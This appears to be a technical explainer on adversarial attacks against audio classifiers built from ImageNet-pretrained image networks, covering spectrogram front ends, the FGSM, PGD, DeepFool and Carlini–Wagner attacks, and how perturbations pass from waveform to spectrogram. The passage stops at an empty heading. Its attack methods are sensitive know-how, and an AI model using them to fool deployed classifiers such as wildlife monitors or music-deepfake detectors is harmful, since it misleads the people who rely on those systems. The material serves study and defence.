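# Adversarial attacks on audio classifiers built from ImageNet-pretrained image networks

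## How an image network is made to classify sound

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a recording to one or more categories, such as a siren, a barking dog or a species of bird. Many audio classifiers use a convolutional neural network that was first trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled pictures. These classifiers convert each recording into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional array showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment, and pass it to the network. The network slides small filters across the array and combines their responses layer by layer to compute a score for each category. Filters learned from photographs are a useful starting point for classifying spectrograms, and anyone can download them.

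An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Image networks are vulnerable to these examples, and so are the audio classifiers built from image networks. The network in an audio classifier receives a spectrogram, but most attackers can only supply a sound, so the steps that turn the sound into a spectrogram affect whether an attack works.

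### From waveform to class scores

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the air pressure at the microphone. A five-second clip at 32,000 samples per second has 160,000 of them. The front end is the fixed series of steps that turns these samples into the array the network receives. *Perch 2.0* (2025), which describes Google's model for animal sounds, gives typical front-end settings for a clip of this length. In *ChiroEcho*, Ghani, Eversteijn and colleagues (2026) put the same front end before an ImageNet-pretrained network that identifies European bats.

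The front end begins with a short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which measures the frequency content of short overlapping slices of the sound. Each slice lasts 20 milliseconds (640 samples) and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds (320 samples), so the clip yields 500 slices. For slice m and frequency number k, the transform is

X[m, k] = Σₙ w[n] · x[320m + n] · exp(−2πikn / 1024), for n = 0 to 639

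where x is the waveform and w is a window that fades the slice in and out. The sum is large when the slice contains a wave of that frequency. Each X[m, k] is a complex number, whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its phase, or timing. The front end keeps the size and discards the phase. What remains is an array of 500 moments by 513 frequencies, the frequencies lying 31.25 Hz apart.

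Next the front end pools the 513 frequencies into 128 bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. The usual formula for this spacing, the mel scale, is mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700). Between 60 Hz and 16 kHz, the range in Perch 2.0, neighbouring bands lie about 18 Hz apart at the bottom and about 400 Hz apart at the top. The value of band b is a weighted sum over the frequencies near its centre:

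M[m, b] = Σₖ F[b, k] · |X[m, k]|²

Perch's front end, like many others, omits the squaring. The last step takes the logarithm, with a floor of 0.00001 so that silence does not produce minus infinity. On the logarithmic scale, doubling the energy in a band adds the same amount whether the band was loud or quiet. The result is a log-mel spectrogram of 64,000 numbers.

Image networks expect inputs on a particular numerical scale, so most pipelines then normalise the array by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Some developers reuse the statistics of ImageNet photographs, as Sunday did in *Detecting Musical Deepfakes* (2025), with means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for the three colour channels. Others measure the statistics of their own spectrograms. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues,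 2025) used a mean of −13.369 and a standard deviation of 13.162. With those values, a change of 0.1 in the network's input equals a change of about 1.3 in the log-mel spectrogram before scaling. The size of an attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing at which step the attacker measured it.

Many convolutional networks accept arrays of various shapes, so they can take the 500 by 128 array without resizing. Other pipelines resize it like a photograph. *Robust Bioacoustic Detection via Richly Labelled Synthetic Soundscape Augmentation* (2025) describes a detector that resamples each spectrogram to 256 by 256 pixels, which blends every cell with its neighbours. The detector also replaces the plain logarithm with per-channel energy normalisation, a kind of automatic volume control applied separately to each frequency band.

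A colour photograph has red, green and blue channels, but a spectrogram has only one. The simplest fix is to copy the spectrogram into all three channels. Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020), in *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, got better results by filling the channels with three different log-mel spectrograms of the same sound. They used slices of 25, 50 and 100 milliseconds, starting every 10, 25 and 50 milliseconds respectively. Shorter slices show more precisely when a click occurs, while longer ones make it easier to separate two close pitches. A five-second clip gives roughly 500, 200 and 100 columns, so they resized all three spectrograms to 250 columns.

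The network has two parts, a pretrained backbone that produces features and a final layer that turns them into scores. In Perch 2.0, the backbone is an EfficientNet-B3, a compact convolutional network with 12 million parameters. It reduces the clip to a grid of 5 by 3 positions with 1,536 features at each. Averaging over the grid gives a single list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. The original final layer of an ImageNet network turns its embedding into scores for 1,000 kinds of object, which can't be used to classify sounds such as dog barks. The developer replaces that layer with a new one that starts with random weights and has one output per sound category. Sunday's detector of machine-generated music has two outputs, one for human and one for generated.

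### Other ways to draw the same sound

The power spectrogram, |X[m, k]|², is usable without mel pooling, and some classifiers take it with a logarithmic frequency axis. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) go the other way and compress the log-mel spectrogram further. For each column, with B bands, coefficient j is

c[m, j] = Σ_b log M[m, b] · cos(πj(b − ½) / B), for b = 1 to B

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are computed by applying a cosine transform to the log-mel spectrum. The low coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and engineers usually keep only the first 13 to 40. *Training Neural Audio Classifiers with Few Data* (Pons, Serrà and Serra, 2018) kept 20, added their first and second differences over time, and took the mean and standard deviation of each, which reduced each clip to 120 numbers. MFCCs can also serve as an image. *Overview of BirdCLEF+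 2025* (Cañas, Kahl and colleagues) describes a system whose MFCC branch feeds an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 and whose mel branch feeds a network that starts from random weights.

A wavelet transform replaces the fixed slice with a short wave, ψ, that the analyst stretches and shifts:

W(s, τ) = (1/√s) · ∫ x(t) · ψ*((t − τ)/s) dt

Here s is the stretch, τ is the position in time and the star marks the complex conjugate. Stretched waves pick out low frequencies over long spans, and squeezed waves pick out high frequencies with fine timing, whereas the STFT uses the same 20-millisecond window at every frequency. The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) restricts s to powers of two. Several studies of attacks on audio classifiers call their wavelet-based time-frequency image a DWT spectrogram.

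How the sound is turned into an image affects ordinary accuracy. Palanisamy and colleagues compared log spectrograms, log-mel spectrograms, MFCCs and gammatone spectrograms (whose bands imitate the filters of the inner ear) on a small network and chose log-mel. *Can Tokens Compete?* (Miyaguchi, Gustineli and Cheung, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to identify animals from field recordings. A finer mel resolution and a decibel scale raised one network's area under the ROC curve from 0.827 to 0.859, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

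### How much of the network to retrain

With a frozen backbone, the developer keeps every pretrained weight fixed and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. *DINO-A* (2026) uses the strictest version, the linear probe, in which that classifier is a single linear layer. The method takes little compute and can work well when the backbone suits the task. Miyaguchi and colleagues froze Perch 2.0, which was trained on animal recordings, and scored 0.866 with a linear classifier and 0.920 with small neural networks.

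Fine-tuning means training some or all of the pretrained weights further on the new task. Ghani and colleagues trained the whole backbone and the new layers together at one learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A savanna monitoring study, *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), likewise fine-tunes two small ImageNet networks on log-mel spectrograms. Pons and colleagues started with a network pretrained on AudioSet, a collection of about two million YouTube clips with sound labels. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the pretrained layers and 0.1 for the new one, so that a few dozen training clips would not overwrite what the network had already learned.

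A developer may also change the first layer to accept a single channel, as Ghani and colleagues did. This need not discard any pretrained knowledge, because the developer can sum the layer's three colour filters into one. If all three channels hold copies of the spectrogram s, the original layer computes R⋆s + G⋆s + B⋆s, where R, G and B are the colour filters and ⋆ is convolution. This equals (R + G + B)⋆s, so the summed filter gives the same output. Bu, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *GAFX*, instead averaged the input weights of an ImageNet-pretrained network, which gives the same response at a third of the strength.

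### What photographs contribute

The standard evidence that ImageNet weights help with sound comes from Palanisamy and colleagues. They fine-tuned three well-known image networks for 70 passes through the data and trained the same designs from random weights for 450. Two of their three test collections, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, recur throughout the research on attacks. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second environmental recordings in 50 classes, from chirping birds to car horns, and its subset ESC-10 has 400 clips in ten classes. UrbanSound8K has 8,732 city sounds of up to four seconds in ten classes. ESC-50 comes in five official parts and UrbanSound8K in ten, and researchers test on each part in turn after training on the rest. The third collection, GTZAN, has 1,000 half-minute music clips in ten genres.

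| Network | ESC-50, ImageNet / random start | UrbanSound8K, ImageNet / random start | GTZAN, ImageNet / random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 91.16% / 72.50% | 85.14% / 76.32% | 91.39% / 88.50% |
| ResNet | 90.65% / 67.40% | 84.76% / 73.26% | 91.09% / 87.90% |
| Inception | 87.34% / 64.50% | 84.37% / 75.24% | 90.00% / 86.30% |

Palanisamy and colleagues attribute the gains to the small size of the datasets. This fits ESC-50, which has 40 clips per class, but it fits GTZAN less well. GTZAN has 100 clips per class, and its gain was only about three points, smaller than the gain on the much larger UrbanSound8K.

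They then examined which parts of the network produce the benefit, using a DenseNet, which has four blocks of layers, on ESC-50. The first test used SVCCA, a measure of correlation between two sets of features, to compare each layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning. The early layers computed nearly the same features of a spectrogram after fine-tuning on sound as before it. Their individual weights may still have changed, because SVCCA compares only outputs.

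Palanisamy and colleagues reached about 90% accuracy when they started only the first three blocks from ImageNet weights, and pretrained weights in the fourth block added nothing. Freezing the first two blocks during fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3%, while freezing the third lowered it by nearly 10%. Accuracy stayed at about 90% when they deleted the fourth block, but fell to about 85% when they deleted the third as well. The early blocks thus need little change for sound, and most of the adaptation happens in the third, at least for one design on one collection of 2,000 clips. The public weights may therefore closely match part of the network an attacker is targeting.

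Their explanation is that ImageNet networks are good edge detectors. Tracing the networks' decisions back to the input showed that they relied on high-energy regions of the spectrogram and the boundaries around those regions, much as they use the outlines of objects in photographs.

### Where these classifiers are in use

Wildlife monitoring is the clearest current example of image networks being used to classify sound. In their overview of the 2025 BirdCLEF+ contest, which drew more than 2,000 teams, Cañas and colleagues found that log-mel inputs were typical and EfficientNet backbones especially popular. *Tackling Domain Shift in Bird Audio Classification via Transfer Learning*, by Sydorskyi and Gonçalves, describes the second-place system. They regard ImageNet weights as a strong start, but train the networks on 819,032 additional recordings, mostly of birds, before training on the contest's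 own data. With this extra stage, one network's score on the hidden test set rose from 0.871 to 0.889, while the other's fell from 0.875 to 0.872.

A year later, the margin between ImageNet and bird-audio weights was small. *What Moves, and What Misleads, the BirdCLEF+ 2026 Leaderboard* (Lu and Tsai, 2026) reports on a system that placed 13th. Its two networks that started from ImageNet weights each scored 0.935 on the public part of the test, and the four that started from bird-audio weights scored between 0.934 and 0.938. For bats, Ghani and colleagues compared ImageNet weights with those of Perch 2.0, using the same front end and architecture. The ImageNet weights gave a higher mean average precision for species (0.694 against 0.672) but a lower F1 score (0.836 against 0.845). The team made the ImageNet version its default.

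Image networks can also be used to detect synthetic music. Sunday fine-tuned ResNet18, a small 18-layer image network, on mel spectrograms of 10,746 ten-second clips, half made by humans and half by music generators. The network classified 88.5% of unmodified clips correctly.

Newer designs now do better on general sound recognition. A spectrogram transformer cuts the log-mel spectrogram into patches and combines them using attention, which lets every patch influence every other. *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) gives the usual layout as 128 mel bands in patches of 16 by 16, or about 250 patches for five seconds of sound at 100 columns per second. Some of these transformers still start from ImageNet training. *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (2026) lists the Audio Spectrogram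 Transformer (AST) with an ImageNet start at 88.7% on ESC-50, below the DenseNet of 2020. The new model in the same paper, pretrained on AudioSet without labels, reaches 98.6%. *AudioMosaic* (2026) concludes that, for general-purpose use, self-supervised training on audio, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings, beats pretraining on other kinds of data.

That lesson does not hold in every field. Miyaguchi and colleagues put the same linear classifier on six frozen networks and entered each in the 2026 contest. Two convolutional networks for bird sounds, Perch 2.0 and BirdNET, scored 0.866 and 0.814. AST and two other transformers pretrained on AudioSet scored between 0.777 and 0.780, although AST and one of the others had exceeded 95% on ESC-50. Convolutional networks on log-mel spectrograms are therefore still worth attacking and defending in 2026, especially where the sounds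 are unusual and there are few labelled examples.

### Who the attacker is

Heinrich and colleagues write the basic attack as a search. Let f be the classifier, x its input, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Here it limits the change to each entry of the array separately (an ℓ∞ constraint). Without a budget, an attacker could fool a bird classifier by replacing the birdsong with an unrelated sound. Random distortion differs from an adversarial attack because it isn't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. Sunday, for example, shifted the pitch and tempo of songs by random amounts to imitate someone evading detection.

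The search above is untargeted, because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "human" for a generated song, and minimises the loss for that label. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but they differ with 50, and the targeted attack is usually harder. Heinrich and colleagues also consider attacks on the embedding, which push the backbone's features away from their original values or towards values the attacker chooses, without using any label.

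Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients, which show how the loss changes with each entry of the input. A black-box attack does not use the target's weights. Heinrich and colleagues use "gray-box" for attackers with partial information, such as confidence scores, but in wider usage attacks that rely on returned scores also count as black-box. The distinction is less clear for classifiers built on ImageNet weights, because an attacker with no access to the fine-tuned model can still download the pretrained network it was built from.

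Heinrich and colleagues altered the log-mel spectrogram directly, which a real attacker could do only from inside the system, for example by tampering with stored spectrograms or with the software between the front end and the network. Someone who uploads a song to a streaming service controls only the audio file. Someone who hides a loudspeaker near a wildlife recorder controls even less, because wind, distance and the microphone all change the sound before it reaches the front end. Either of them might know every weight in the network and still be unable to change one cell of the spectrogram without affecting others. With Perch 2.0's settings, nearly every sample falls into two overlapping slices, so changing one column generally changes its neighbour too.

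An attacker inside the system can use any array that a sound can produce, as well as arrays that no sound can produce. A successful attack on the spectrogram therefore does not show that a playable sound could have the same effect. However, a classifier that withstands every change to the spectrogram within some budget also withstands every sound whose spectrogram stays within that budget.

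## How a small change in a sound reaches the network

Neural networks learn through backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same method to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value. For an attacker who can change the spectrogram directly, these values are the spectrogram's cells. An attacker who can only supply audio needs the gradient for each sample of the waveform, and so must also apply the chain rule through the front end, which converts the waveform into a spectrogram.

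### The attack algorithms

In the formulas below, u is the array the attacker alters, which may be a waveform or a spectrogram, and u′ is the altered version. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

u′ = u + ε · sign(∇ᵤ L(f(u), y))

The attack moves every input entry by exactly ε, up where the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change of at most ε per entry would increase it more. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the attack works because networks are close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up. The output of a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m shifts by εmn. For a log-mel spectrogram with 64,000 entries, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the shift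 is 6.4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the output by about 0.025.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote it as

uₜ₊₁ = Clip{uₜ + α · sign(∇ᵤ L(f(uₜ), y))}, starting from u₀ = u

where α is the step size and Clip returns each entry to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. They attacked photographs classified by Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and moved each pixel by one level out of 255 per step. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, but larger budgets barely helped until ε passed 32 levels. At moderate budgets BIM fooled the network more often, with finer changes that left the picture recognisable.

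Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form used by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the clipping with a projection onto the nearest allowed point. When the budget limits each entry separately, this projection is the same as clipping, so BIM and PGD use the same update rule. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Heinrich and colleagues start this way and take ten steps of ε/5, which is enough to move an entry across its whole allowed range.

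Attacks with the same name can differ between papers. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) attacks spectrogram images and prints a BIM formula in which the step size equals the whole budget, ε. Each pixel can then only keep its original value or move up or down by ε, except where it is clipped at the ends of the pixel scale, so the attack loses much of the benefit of small steps. The paper also distinguishes BIM-a, which stops at the first wrong label, from BIM-b, which runs for a fixed number of steps.

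DeepFool has no budget. It searches for the smallest change that alters the label, measuring size by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, f(u) = w·u + b, the boundary between the classes is flat and the shortest route to it is perpendicular:

r = −f(u) · w / ‖w‖²

With more classes, the attacker treats the network as linear around the current input and estimates the distance to each wrong class k as

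|fₖ(u) − f_y(u)| / ‖∇fₖ(u) − ∇f_y(u)‖

where fₖ is the score for class k and y is the label the network started with. The attacker steps to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes everything and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, multiplied the total change by 1.02 to push the input across the boundary. The method does not guarantee the true minimum. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its average change was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat flatters DeepFool, since FGSM limits the largest single change and makes no attempt to keep the ℓ2 norm small.

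Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also look for a small change, but they combine its size and its success in one quantity. For a chosen wrong label t, the attacker minimises

‖u′ − u‖² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(u′) − Zₜ(u′), −κ)

Here Zᵢ is the network's score for class i before conversion to a probability. The second term falls as the target's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. An untargeted attack compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels. The constant c balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest value for which the attack succeeds. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write u′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1) and search over v, which can take any value. For audio samples between −1 and 1, tanh(v) alone would be enough.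 A spectrogram in decibels has no natural limits, so the attacker has to choose a range first.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues use two more attacks. L-BFGS, named after an optimisation routine, minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for a target label. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes as few cells as possible, choosing those that most affect the target label's score.

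FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the change, so the useful measure is how often they succeed. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner nearly always succeed, so the size of the change they need is more informative. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) applied both kinds of attack to the waveform. They tested five classifiers on 246 clips from 41 classes and mention no pretraining. At an SNR of 20 dB, white noise fooled the classifiers 21% of the time and FGSM 31%. On the four classifiers that take log-mel spectrograms, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner succeeded on at least 99.6% of clips at average SNRs between 49 and 56 dB, with perturbations about 30 dB quieter than FGSM's. A classifier that withstands FGSM on the waveform may therefore still be very easy to fool with other attacks.

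### Carrying the gradient back to the waveform

To attack the sound itself, researchers rebuild the front end from steps that gradients can pass back through. An early example, *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (2020), describes a front end built with torchaudio, a signal-processing library, and placed before a convolutional network trained on 599 recordings. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) extends the chain to a neural audio codec, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound. Its attack alters the codec's internal code, so the gradient runs back through the logarithm, the mel bands and the STFT, and then through the codec's decoder.

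Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, worked out the derivatives for a speech recogniser whose front end has a window, a Fourier transform, a squared magnitude and a logarithm. Adding the mel bands and the image steps gives the chain for an audio classifier built on an image network:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂V · ∂V/∂N · ∂N/∂S · ∂S/∂M · ∂M/∂P · ∂P/∂X · ∂X/∂x

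| Step | Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Window and STFT | X[m, k] = Σₙ w[n] · x[320m + n] · exp(−2πikn / 1024) | w[n] · exp(−2πikn / 1024) |
| Power | P = Re(X)² + Im(X)² | 2Re(X) and 2Im(X) |
| Mel pooling | M[m, b] = Σₖ F[b, k] · P[m, k] | F[b, k] |
| Logarithm | S = 10 · log₁₀ M | 4.34 / M |
| Normalisation | N = (S − μ) / σ | 1 / σ |
| Resizing | V[i] = Σⱼ R[i, j] · N[j] | R[i, j] |
| Channel copying | I_red = I_green = I_blue = V | 1 per channel, so the three gradients add |

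The STFT spreads out a perturbation because one altered sample affects every frequency in each slice that contains it. A 20-millisecond slice also cannot separate tones closer than about 50 Hz, so a change aimed at one frequency affects nearby ones too.

The power step discards phase, yet phase still determines what a perturbation does. If the original sound contributes X to a bin and the perturbation contributes D, the new power is

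|X + D|² = |X|² + 2|X||D| cos θ + |D|²

where θ is the angle between them. A perturbation in step with the existing wave raises the power, and one in the opposite phase lowers it. At a quarter-turn the middle term vanishes and a small perturbation has almost no effect. The attacker therefore has to get the timing of each added wave right, even though the network never receives the phase.

Mel pooling adds up the energy at neighbouring frequencies. Near 16 kHz, band centres lie about 13 STFT frequencies apart, so an attacker can raise a band's value by adding energy at any of several frequencies. Adding energy at one frequency and removing it at another can leave the value unchanged. At the low end, the centres lie closer together than the STFT frequencies, so neighbouring bands are computed from the same few frequencies and their values largely rise and fall together.

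Normalisation with a fixed mean and standard deviation rescales every change by the same factor and leaves the sign of every gradient the same. FGSM therefore pushes each cell in the same direction whether it is applied before or after this step, and only the scale of ε differs. Some pipelines instead compute the scale from each clip. Three of the classifiers that Subramanian and colleagues attacked divide each log-mel spectrogram by its largest absolute value. If all the logarithms are negative, that value belongs to the quietest cell, and changing that cell rescales the entire array.

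Resizing mixes neighbouring cells. When it shrinks the array, a rise in one column and an equal fall in the next can cancel out. When it enlarges the array, it fills in new cells from existing ones. Resizing a spectrogram of 500 moments by 128 bands to 256 by 256 pixels shrinks the time axis and enlarges the frequency axis. The result has 65,536 pixels, but changes to the original spectrogram can vary them in at most 32,768 independent ways (256 columns times 128 bands). An attacker who alters the resized image directly doesn't have this restriction. The instrument classifier's front end imposes a similar restriction when it repeats a short spectrogram to lengthen it, because one change to the sound then appears in every repeat.

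### Why quiet regions are sensitive

The same added energy changes the decibel level more where the sound is quiet, because the logarithm's derivative is 4.34/M, where M is the energy already in the bin. If an attack adds a power of 0.000001 to a bin that already holds 0.000001, the level rises by 3.01 dB. Adding the same power to a bin that holds 0.01 raises the level by only 0.0004 dB.

These figures assume that the powers add, as they do on average for unrelated waves. An attacker who matches the phase gets larger increases, 6.02 dB in the quiet bin and 0.086 dB in the loud one, so the quiet bin still rises 70 times as much.

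An attacker who wants to change the spectrogram with little added energy should therefore favour quiet regions. Subramanian and colleagues show one example, a glockenspiel note that fades into silence. The Carlini–Wagner attack added noise to the silent end, but DeepFool put little there and spread its noise across the spectrum. The spectrogram cells most sensitive to added noise are not necessarily the ones that most affect the network's decision, and one clip is not enough to tell how often they are the same.

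Quiet regions are also where a listener is most likely to notice added noise, since loud sounds mask faint ones nearby in frequency. Schönherr and colleagues used a model of this masking to limit their perturbations, which made the attack considerably harder. They measured word errors against the sentence they wanted the speech recogniser to output, so a low rate meant a successful attack. The rate was 1.4% without the limit and 64% with a fairly loose version that allowed changes up to 20 dB above the masking thresholds. Better placement of the hidden sentence in time reduced the 64% to 36%.

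The floor under the logarithm limits this sensitivity. If the front end replaces every value below the floor with the floor, the gradient for those values is zero, and a perturbation has no effect until it lifts the cell above the floor. If the front end instead adds a small constant to every value, the gradient stays above zero but can't grow without limit.

The logarithm also makes a gradient quickly become inaccurate as the sound changes. Doubling the power in a quiet cell halves the logarithm's slope there. This may partly explain why one-step FGSM did so poorly on waveforms in Subramanian and colleagues' tests, while attacks that recompute the gradient succeeded almost every time.

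### Three channels that must change together

When a pipeline copies one spectrogram into the red, green and blue channels, any change to the sound changes all three copies equally. But an attack on the three-channel array can treat the channels as separate inputs. FGSM, for example, takes the sign of each channel's gradient separately.

Suppose the gradients of the loss at one cell are 3 for red, −1 for green and −1 for blue. An attack on the array raises red by ε and lowers green and blue by ε, which increases the loss by about 3ε + ε + ε = 5ε. A change to the spectrogram before copying moves all three channels in the same direction, so it increases the loss by only about 3ε − ε − ε = ε. The two attacks are equally strong only if all the nonzero gradients have the same sign.

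The difference can be even larger for filters that detect colour contrasts. A filter that subtracts green from red gives no response when the three channels are identical, so no sound can activate it through an ordinary spectrogram. An attacker who changes the channels separately can activate it strongly by raising red and lowering green.

Carlini and Wagner raise a related doubt about photographs when they count altered pixels, and they reject a measure that lets an attacker change one colour plane without the others. The doubt is stronger for spectrograms, because a photograph can be tinted but the front end cannot produce a tinted spectrogram.

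An attacker can keep the changes to the three channels equal by computing the change before the spectrogram is copied into them, because backpropagation then adds the three channels' gradients automatically. The change also has to be computed before ImageNet normalisation, which divides each channel by a slightly different standard deviation and so makes equal changes slightly unequal. Pipelines that fill the channels with three different spectrograms, as Palanisamy and colleagues did, don't require equal changes, but all three spectrograms must still come from one waveform. If a pipeline colours the spectrogram with a colour map, each energy level has only one valid colour, and an attack on the pixels can produce colours outside the map.

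Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, found a comparable violation in a speaker-identification network. Its front end keeps both halves of the Fourier transform, which mirror each other for any real sound. FGSM and PGD broke this symmetry when applied to the spectrogram, while attacks on the waveform preserved it. A spectrogram must have matching channels and matching halves to correspond to a playable sound, but meeting both conditions does not guarantee that such a sound exists.

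### Translating a budget into sound

In many attacks on spectrograms, ε is given in standardised units, after division by the standard deviation, so converting it to decibels requires that standard deviation. The table uses 20 dB, which is illustrative rather than measured. It also shows the value of 13.162 that Heinrich and colleagues used, assuming it is in decibels.

| ε | Change at an assumed 20 dB spread | Rise in amplitude | Change at a 13.162 dB spread | Rise in amplitude |
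|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 dB | 0.2% | 0.013 dB | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 dB | 2.3% | 0.13 dB | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 1 dB | 12% | 0.66 dB | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 2 dB | 26% | 1.3 dB | 16% |
| 0.2 | 4 dB | 58% | 2.6 dB | 35% |

If the logarithm were a natural one applied to power, the decibel figures for the 13.162 spread would be 4.34 times larger, and ε = 0.01 would be a change of 0.57 dB. Either way, the change to each cell is small. Heinrich and colleagues ran PGD at ε = 0.01 on the spectrograms fed to an ordinarily fine-tuned ConvNeXt, a convolutional image network, and its robustness score fell to 0.02 out of 1. By their formula, the network's mean average precision dropped to about a fifth of its normal value.

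Other papers state ε in 8-bit pixel levels, from 0 to 255. The size of a level in decibels depends on the range the image covers. If 255 levels span 80 dB (again an assumption), one level is 0.31 dB. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to at most 16 levels in most of their experiments because people see a change of that size in a photograph as slight noise, if they notice it at all. On the assumed scale, an increase of 16 levels would be 5 dB, a rise of 78% in amplitude. Even for photographs, the value of ε depends on how the pixels are scaled. One 8-bit level is 1 in Kurakin and colleagues' units, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.007 in Goodfellow and colleagues' units, which apply after GoogLeNet's own conversion.

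Attacks on the sound itself usually report an SNR:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ x² / Σ δ²)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the total energy of the clip with the total energy of the perturbation, while an ε on the spectrogram limits the largest change in any cell. Neither number determines the other. For example, a clip might have one bin of power 0.01 and another of power 0.000001. Adding a perturbation of power 0.000001 to either bin alone gives an SNR of 40 dB. The perturbation changes the spectrogram by at most 0.09 dB in the loud bin, but in the quiet bin it can raise the value by up to 6 dB, or lower it by far more if it cancels the existing wave.

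A change that measures as large in the waveform can also have little or no effect on the spectrogram. Turning up a whole clip by 0.2 dB is a perturbation with an SNR of about 33 dB, and it changes every cell by ε = 0.01 at the assumed 20 dB spread. Flipping the sign of every sample gives an SNR of −6 dB, which suggests a very large attack, but it leaves the spectrogram unchanged.

Travers and colleagues measured each attack in both the waveform and the spectrogram. They ran PGD on the waveform for 100 steps and then added a penalty for changing the spectrogram. For attacks that cut accuracy to 40%, the penalty halved the largest change in the spectrogram but increased the largest change in the waveform by a quarter.

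## From an altered spectrogram back to a playable sound

An attacker who alters the spectrogram fed to the network still needs a sound to upload or play. The front end must convert that sound into the altered spectrogram. Often no sound does this exactly, and the best available one reproduces only part of the alteration. The attacker can avoid this problem by altering the waveform from the start.

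### Why most spectrograms match no sound

A five-second clip at 22,050 samples per second has 110,250 samples. An STFT with 1,024-sample slices that start every 256 samples turns it into 431 slices of 513 frequencies, or 221,103 magnitudes (the sizes of the complex numbers X[m, k]). There are about twice as many magnitudes as samples, so the magnitudes can't all vary independently. The arrays that sounds can produce form a surface of at most 110,250 dimensions in a space of 221,103, and this surface takes up none of the space's volume, just as a line takes up none of a page's area. An array of magnitudes picked at random therefore almost certainly matches no sound.

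The restriction comes from the overlap between slices. With these settings, the slices immediately before and after any slice together contain all of its samples. If both are completely silent, the slice between them must be silent too. No sound can therefore produce a loud column between two silent ones, but an attacker with access to the array can write one.

*Consistent ICA* (Yatabe, 2020) gives the standard test: a complex STFT array, which includes the phases, is consistent if converting it to a waveform and back leaves it unchanged. When Yatabe randomly deleted half the entries of a speech spectrogram, this round trip smoothed over the gaps. It also spread a spike at a single moment and frequency to neighbouring frequencies. FGSM can raise one cell by ε and lower the next by ε, and the smoothing tends to remove such fine patterns.

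An adversarial spectrogram is the spectrogram of a real sound plus a small perturbation, so it lies close to the surface of valid arrays. The closest valid array keeps only the part of the perturbation that runs along that surface. If the perturbation pointed in a random direction, that part would hold about half its energy on average, because the sound has 110,250 samples and the spectrogram has 221,103 values. A perturbation computed from a gradient isn't random, so the share kept could be larger or smaller.

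An array can look like a correct spectrogram and still be far from the STFT of any signal, according to *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019), which is about generating sound rather than attacking classifiers.

Mel pooling with 128 bands reduces the same clip to 128 × 431 = 55,168 log-mel values, about half as many as it has samples. Many different sounds can therefore share one log-mel spectrogram, which gives the attacker some freedom, but some log-mel arrays still match no sound. If the bands cover all frequencies, no sound can produce a loud column between two silent ones. Adjacent bands also overlap, and the window spreads even a pure tone over several STFT frequencies, so a sound can't fill one band and leave both neighbours empty.

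### Are spectrograms and signals interchangeable?

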